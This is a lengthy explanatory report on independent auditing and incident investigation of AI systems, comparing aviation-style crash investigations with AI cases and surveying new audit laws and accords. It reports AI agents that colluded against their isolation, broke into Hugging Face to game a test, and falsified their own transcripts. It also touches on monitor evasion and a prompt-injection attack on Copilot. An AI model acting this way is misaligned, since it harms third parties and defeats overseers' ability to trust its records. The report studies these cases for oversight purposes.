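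Gyges's third objection is the hardest to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the state, and a bank can't remove them. Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Doing so would hurt its reputation, which gives METR some protection, but a company would be most willing to accept that damage when it had something serious to hide.

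### Conclusions without the evidence

Amodei promised no editorial control, but under the terms that followed, Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. It used a right of this kind heavily in the November assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Readers mostly have to take METR's word for its conclusions, whereas a little over a year earlier the redactions to its work were small and METR judged them reasonable.

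Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the information was that it could speed up other AI developers. This is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because faster progress elsewhere is one of the dangers the assessment was about. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any good evidence on the subject, and the company that decides how to apply it benefits from secrecy.

According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to put it together. This makes the redactions a greater loss to readers, since other experts might have read the same figures differently. METR also noted that criticising redactions could jeopardise its future access, so it has an interest in what it says about them.

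The terms did give METR one useful protection, the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Without that right, readers would have seen the benchmark analysis and might have taken it for the whole case. METR also published a table describing what it could and could not discuss. METR itself saw the evidence withheld from the public, whereas an accountant whose client withholds records cannot give a clean opinion. The abandoned check on computing power was different, because even METR could not reach a conclusion on it.

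METR has tried to make companies more comfortable sharing information with evaluators. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These measures make it easier for a company to show evaluators its secrets, but they don't help people who read the evaluations.

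Others could still check the full evidence that the public can't see. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator could also repeat the analysis with the same access and publish whether it reached the same estimate. That would reveal no more secrets than the first report did. It would also fit a point that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made about the embedding scheme. EconoTimes reports her view that access needs to come with expertise and repeatable tests.

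## How are accidents and incidents investigated?

An investigation starts with a known outcome, such as a death or a deleted database, and works backwards, whereas an audit starts with a criterion and looks for evidence that a system meets it. Investigators establish a timeline, look for the points at which events could have gone differently, and ask why they did not. Knowing the outcome greatly narrows the search. Before the PocketOS accident, an auditor would have had to guess which of the company's files and tokens mattered, but afterwards anyone could start from the token that the agent had used.

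Investigating a single accident reveals little about how often similar accidents happen, and hindsight can make a warning sign look clearer than it was. Aviation, health care and heavy industry therefore collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, so analysts can look for patterns across many cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) presents these reporting systems as a model for AI agents. It describes a case closer to a near miss than an accident, in which security testers emailed malicious instructions to Microsoft 365 Copilot and extracted a user's sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

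### The aviation model

Under international civil aviation rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents in the air and on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines for the same purpose. It can demand records and testimony, inspect wreckage and enter a company's premises. It then publishes the facts, determines a probable cause and makes recommendations.

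The NTSB does not assign blame. Its regulations describe investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties", and federal law bars lawyers from using any part of its accident reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. An engineer who admits a mistake to the NTSB therefore has less reason to fear that the report will be used in court. Police, prosecutors and injured people can still try to establish blame, but they have to make their own case.

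The NTSB usually invites the manufacturer to take part because it knows the machine best. This gives the company some influence over how investigators interpret the evidence, but the NTSB leads the investigation and decides what to publish.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber gave investigators a comprehensive set of data from the trip and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses this data to reconstruct the last seconds:

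| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Either stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
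| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No new classification | Operator took the steering wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification. As she walked steadily across the road, the system therefore kept treating her as a new object with no known direction of travel. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

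The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to intervene, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, not to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

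A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked when the system first classified Herzberg as a bicycle. It was then nearly 50 metres away from her, and needed about 40 metres to stop within the limits that Uber's software set on the force of braking and how quickly that force could build up. When the system recognised an emergency, the car was only about 22 metres away.

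The inward-facing camera showed the operator looking down for long periods towards where she had put her phone. Herzberg appeared in the forward-facing video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who went to the site at the same hour on the following days found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

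The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors including Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Naming the operator first may seem harsh, since Uber had made her the last safeguard and operators who watch a mostly reliable machine tend to lose concentration. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk, and it addressed all its recommendations to organisations.

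Uber said that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). This is only modest evidence of how the car would have handled a different unexpected situation, because the claim came from Uber itself and concerned a crash it had already studied.

The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. In December 2019, it sent recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety, including one to require companies testing automated cars to submit a safety self-assessment (NTSB, 2019). It asked for a response within 90 days. NHTSA replied on 6 March 2020, but had no duty to agree (NHTSA, 2020).

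### When a company controls the evidence

Uber cooperated with an agency that could have compelled it to hand over the data. Two later cases show how much investigators depend on a company's cooperation.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable.

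Cruise had video of the whole event, and its staff met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that it had seen only the footage up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, concluded that staff had wanted to rely on the video to show what had happened. Poor internet connections had interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid another $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. The car's recorder had worked, but the regulators depended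 on Cruise's staff to show them the recording.

The other case began on 25 April 2019 in Florida, when George McGee bent down to pick up a phone while Tesla's Autopilot was on. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

Minutes after the crash, the car sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. For years, Tesla said it could not find the data. An expert working for the victims' side then recovered traces of it from the car's computer, and Tesla acknowledged that the data was on its servers. The company blamed mistakes and denied hiding anything. The victims' side learned what the car had recorded only because they could pay a specialist and a court gave them access to the computer.

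In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a bystander's death in a crash involving a Model S's automated driving. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that the jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge let the award stand, and Tesla appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

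A lawsuit can compel a company to produce evidence, but is a slow way to learn about a safety problem. The jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash. Lawyers also look for evidence that bears on their client's claim, which may not include everything an engineer would need to prevent another crash. Many such cases end in a private settlement, and the public may learn nothing from them.

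### Crash reports and statutory inspectors

NHTSA penalised Cruise under a standing order that it first issued in June 2021. The order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system such as Autopilot, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under a version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report a crash that kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. They report less serious crashes of fully automated cars monthly if the crash causes more than $1,000 of property damage.

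The regulator learns from these reports about crashes that might otherwise stay private, and the reports helped make Waymo's comparison with human drivers possible. But each report is the company's own account, and the company can ask NHTSA to keep the written description confidential. NHTSA does not automatically get the car's full log under the order, although it can demand more information when it opens an investigation.

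Britain plans to apply the aviation model directly. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for statutory inspectors who will investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. They will be able to enter premises, demand information and take away evidence, and obstructing them will be an offence. Their purpose will be to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. The government aims to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027, so no inspector has yet used these powers to investigate a crash.

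### The Hugging Face investigation

No equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates incidents involving AI agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders could study OpenAI's records only on terms the company accepted.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym when they attacked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behaviour. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

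OpenAI let three people investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They describe their work in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice, for six days in total. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and could ask for data but not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves.

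The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. The investigators couldn't tell from such a selection how typical those agents were. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. Some were already in the first set, so the investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, all including the agents' raw chains of thought.

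To test how complete this collection was, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the action in the transcripts that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. An auditor can use the same method whenever two sets of records cover the same events.

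Their main findings were:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack.
- About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.
- The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.
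- The test contributed to the behaviour. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the way the instructions demand, and agents with impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat.

The Decoder reported in July that the agents were trying to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues later found that they were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many agents were already confident that their own task had no solution. Removing the answers from Hugging Face would therefore not have removed the main motive.

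### Too much evidence to read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read in six days. They gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of findings. The investigators checked samples by hand but had to accept much of the rest.

Wijk and colleagues used one of the models under investigation to examine the evidence. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made their account too charitable. It also made mistakes that they missed for some time. They found no case of it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer could have repeated part of the analysis as a check, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model see its confidential records.

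The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. They did accept free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

### Scope and redactions

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations and covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

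It also limited the dates to 26 June – 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last week. But OpenAI had disclosed in a public talk that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that their intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July.

Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. In a letter to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) described posts stretching over weeks and cited reporting in *The New York Times* that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues wrote that agents had communicated through other channels and that the wider pattern was outside their scope, so the posts do not contradict their report. But someone who read only that report could easily have underestimated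 how widespread the behaviour was.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public one. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked them as paraphrases. They stated at the top of the public report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

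In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. A public agency would feel this pressure less, because companies could not refuse its next investigation.

Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation (Washington Examiner, *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*) and gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions (midian182, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*). METR's president testified to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, and to say whether it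 had refused the investigators any information. Senators can demand answers in a way that METR cannot, but their written questions still fall far short of an engineer's examination of the logs.

### What falsified transcripts mean for logs as evidence

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were all small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they saw no sign that it had.

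Transcripts still have some value as evidence. The investigators could still trace messages from one set of records to the other, and the agents showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, which often openly described cheating. But if an agent had any means of influencing what went into a transcript, an investigator can no longer treat that transcript as a neutral record, even if a hash chain protects it.

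Hugging Face's own records offer an outside check on the transcripts. In a forensic analysis, the company counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. If a transcript showed harmless activity when its servers recorded an attack, the conflict would expose the false entry. But the transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct approximate ones. In October, a post listed in METR's *Updates* argued that developers should protect the tools they use to observe agents as carefully as other security-critical systems.

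### How much power did the investigators have?

The cases differ more in the investigators' powers than in the quality of the recordings:

| Case | Who investigated | Could they compel evidence? | Who set the scope? | Who controlled publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | NTSB | Yes | NTSB | NTSB |
| Cruise, 2023 | State and federal regulators; a law firm hired by Cruise | The regulators could, but the law firm could not | Each regulator within its powers; Cruise for the law firm | The regulators for their findings; Cruise for the law firm's report |
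| Tesla, 2019 crash | The victims' lawyers and experts | Yes, through the court | The legal claims | The court |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Two METR staff and one from Redwood | No | OpenAI, by agreement | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

An agency that investigates AI incidents would need both legal power and technical skill. California's regulators had considerable power over Cruise but did not know at first what to ask for. METR and Redwood had the skill to analyse the transcripts, but without legal power they depended on a company's willingness to extend their access. An agency would also need to act quickly, before a company overwrites its logs or withdraws a model.

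### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had set out what a fuller investigation would involve. It wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents clearly violate people's intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead this work or at least review it thoroughly. METR had documented 44 such incidents across four companies in its pilot earlier in the year.

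The proposal, as The Decoder summarises it, has two parts. In one, investigators would establish what happened: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. In the other, investigators would look for the root cause by trying to trace the behaviour to particular parts of the model's training. This part would also cover whether the behaviour had appeared suddenly and whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

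The second part matters because, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out, the same bad action could come from a misunderstanding or from deliberate subversion. A simple filter that blocks certain commands may be enough for a model that misunderstood its instructions. But a model trying to get around its restrictions will look for a way past the filter, so the developer will need stronger and more expensive protection.

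METR asks for four main kinds of access, only some of which the investigators had at OpenAI:

| What METR proposes | What happened in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
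| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

Without access to the main model, the investigators could not rerun the situation with small changes to learn, for example, whether agents with solvable tasks would also have joined the attack. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests, but the investigators could not test this within their scope. Developers could help by preserving any model involved in a serious incident, much as airlines must preserve wreckage.

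For the deepest investigations, METR also suggests ablation experiments, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is the most direct way to test whether something in training caused the behaviour, but repeating even part of a large model's training can be very expensive. Researchers could try it first on a smaller model, but that model might never have behaved that way.

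METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower inquiry. It has an interest in the proposal, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, partly to investigate AI incidents. More importantly, the proposal, like the work at OpenAI, depends on the developer's consent unless a law requires access. A company could agree to a quick account of what its agents did and then decline the slower inquiry into how it had trained them to do it.

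## What do laws and official agreements require of auditors?

A developer can turn away an investigator it invited, but not an auditor required by law. Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026. The value of these audits depends largely on what the auditors must check.

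Suppose a developer's published plan says that it will test each new model with 50 questions about biological weapons, and release the model if it answers fewer than 40 correctly. An auditor could ask three questions about this developer:

| Question | What the auditor needs | How a dangerous model could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its own plan? | Test records and the release decision | The plan is weak: human experts might average only 25 |
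| Do the plan and the company's conduct meet an outside standard? | The same records, and a standard | The standard omits a danger or is out of date |
| Is the model safe enough to release? | Access to the model, expertise, and a definition of "enough" | The auditor overlooks something or misjudges it |

Checking whether a company followed its own plan is the easiest of these tasks, and two auditors with the same records should usually agree. But the company wrote the standard it is being checked against. The public mostly wants to know about safety, and judging that depends much more on the auditor's skill and access.

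### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, applies to companies that train frontier models. It defines these as general-purpose models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, need an audit. A model trained with less computation would fall outside the law even if it were as capable as one the law covers.

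The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. An accident like the one at PocketOS is far too small to meet this definition.

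New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and the EU requires audits of large online platforms. But the frontier AI laws of California and New York State require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act. That section requires a developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, follow it, and review it every year. The subjects include danger thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from using models inside the company. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

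The Act specifies which subjects a framework must address but sets almost no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a developer must describe how it sets danger thresholds but may set them wherever it likes. The auditor therefore mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework.

The auditor's report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The same section of the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has reason to compare a developer's public claims with its private evidence. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Anthropic's sentence about research speeding up "but not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be allowed, though METR found it defensible but not very informative.

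The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section. For incidents, the audit covers only what the developer has committed to do in its own framework.

### Independence, access and publication in Illinois

A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a firm like Accenture, which is both a paid evaluator of Anthropic and a major customer. Auditors must also have worked with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to meet this requirement at first.

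The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may forbid note-taking and copying, or require auditors to read documents on its premises. The Act does not mention interviews or access to the model, so an auditor who wants them may have to argue that they are necessary. The auditor has some leverage because audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and the accountants' rules, at least, forbid a clean conclusion when a company withholds evidence.

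The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods, and the kinds of information they reviewed. These requirements cover much of what an audit card would contain, but not how long the audit took or whether anyone reviewed the audit.

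Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and if they request access, the Act entitles them only to a version with permitted redactions. The people who enforce the law may therefore often start with no more information than the public. Another provision keeps any unredacted copy they hold out of public records, so lawmakers evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

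A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act does not let anyone block a model's release because of a bad audit.

The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the size threshold if that is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may wait well beyond January for a report. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers hold a trial audit first to find problems early.

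Developers could eventually meet Illinois's requirements by following federal rules instead. The state agency may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if, among other conditions, the federal requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are equivalent or stricter.

### California's rules for auditors

California's Senate Bill 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, provides for the designation of AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The criteria must take account of technical staff, conflicts of interest, and independence from the company under assessment.

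The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing a designation. Possible grounds include misrepresentation in an audit report, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Verification organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. California's rule is looser than Illinois's because it requires that financial relationships not affect an auditor's judgement but does not ban financial interests outright.

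Each designated organisation must report every year on its methods and any changes to its governance and funding. It doesn't have to report what it found at particular companies. Designation could therefore help a customer choose a competent auditor, but the customer would still have to find out whether that auditor had judged a system's safety or only checked paperwork.

A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Virginia is still studying whether to license AI auditing organisations.

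SB 813 began as a much more ambitious bill. In an early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, one set would have covered compliance with the law and the other would have covered systems that substantially exceed its requirements.

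The final law omits the presumption and the two sets of standards. The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, and hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

### The White House accord

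On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They also agreed to have a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

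The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A safety monitoring team of its own staff, a contract with an outside auditor, and a public plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
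| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls and, as an aim rather than a firm promise, a first compliance review by independent board members |

The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards, so a company could hire its auditor and then write the criteria for the audit. The auditor might point out vague criteria, but if it helped write them, it would later be checking its own work. Because the standards are internal, six companies could all pass their audits under different criteria.

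The auditor's task is also unclear. In September, the task was to assess whether a company's controls work. The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", which would be a much larger job. An accounting firm might test controls well but be poorly equipped to judge whether a model is dangerous.

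Stan points out that the companies set no deadline for the auditors. The reported terms also leave open what auditors may see, whether anyone outside the company will read their reports, and what happens if the controls fail. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai calls the gap in the accord a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules about who may audit.

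The pledge will probably change some companies more than others. Anthropic had brought in Accenture and METR before the December deadlines were set. For xAI, which had one of the lowest scores in the 2025 transparency index, even a modest outside audit could be a substantial change. The companies also wrote in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

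As it stands, the accord would probably not replace the Illinois audit. It is voluntary, and its reported commitments do not include incident reporting, which Illinois requires of any federal substitute.

Congress has not passed an audit requirement. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before release. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session begins in January 2027.

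### Outside evaluation in Europe

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, focuses on testing models. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, the code calls for testing by qualified independent evaluators as well as by the developer.

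A developer does not need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is sensible when evaluators are scarce, although a developer that searches half-heartedly could benefit from it.

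After release, signatories are also supposed to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Illinois Act doesn't explicitly guarantee any of this access. But an Illinois auditor would have to check whether the company follows its security plan, which an evaluator testing the model for dangerous abilities may never learn. A developer subject to both the Act and the signatories' agreement could end up with evidence about the model's dangerous abilities and about whether the company follows its plan.

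The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is much weaker. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Auditors could not use "where appropriate" as a criterion, because a company that had done no outside testing could claim that none was appropriate.

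### Should audits be compulsory?

Voluntary audits give companies too much control over the subjects that matter most. Anthropic could drop METR's check of its computing power midway, and any company in METR's pilot could have left without explanation. A company that invites scrutiny also bears costs and embarrassment that a more secretive competitor avoids. A legal duty applies to both. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, argued that the state should have safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", as quoted by the Illinois Senate Democrats.

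A mandate also gives firms a reason to train auditors before there is much voluntary demand. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise.

Critics of mandates can argue that auditors have no settled standard to audit against. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but those standards come mainly from other fields. Two competent AI auditors might disagree about whether an undocumented safety test is a "material deviation" or a clerical error. California's criteria for auditors could help, but they are due the same day Illinois's audit requirement begins.

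This objection is strongest against a law that requires auditors to certify models as safe. It is weaker against the Illinois audit, because auditors can use a company's own promises as criteria when those promises are specific. They can check whether the company ran the tests it promised without first deciding how much risk society should accept.

But that solution makes box-ticking more likely. Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so the easiest way to comply is to promise little. A promise to "test every model for cyberattack abilities before staff use it" is much more likely to lead to a fine than a promise to "consider appropriate testing". Companies were already weakening their frameworks more often than strengthening them before any such penalty existed. Illinois requires developers to publish and justify material changes within 30 days, which makes it harder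 to weaken a framework unnoticed, but an outside minimum standard would address the problem more directly.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took roughly half a person-year. A company with $500 million in revenue could afford even an audit that took ten times as much work. The company's own staff would also have to spend time on it, and every outsider with access to secrets creates some risk of a leak. These burdens would matter much more if lawmakers extended the duty to small companies.

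A more serious worry is that audits may protect companies instead of the public. This could have happened under California's abandoned presumption of reasonable care. An injured person would have had to overcome a certificate from a body that the developer had probably paid, even though the certificate might have covered little of what went wrong. Supporters could argue that the legal protection would have encouraged companies to volunteer for certification. The final wording lets a court consider what the auditor examined and how well.

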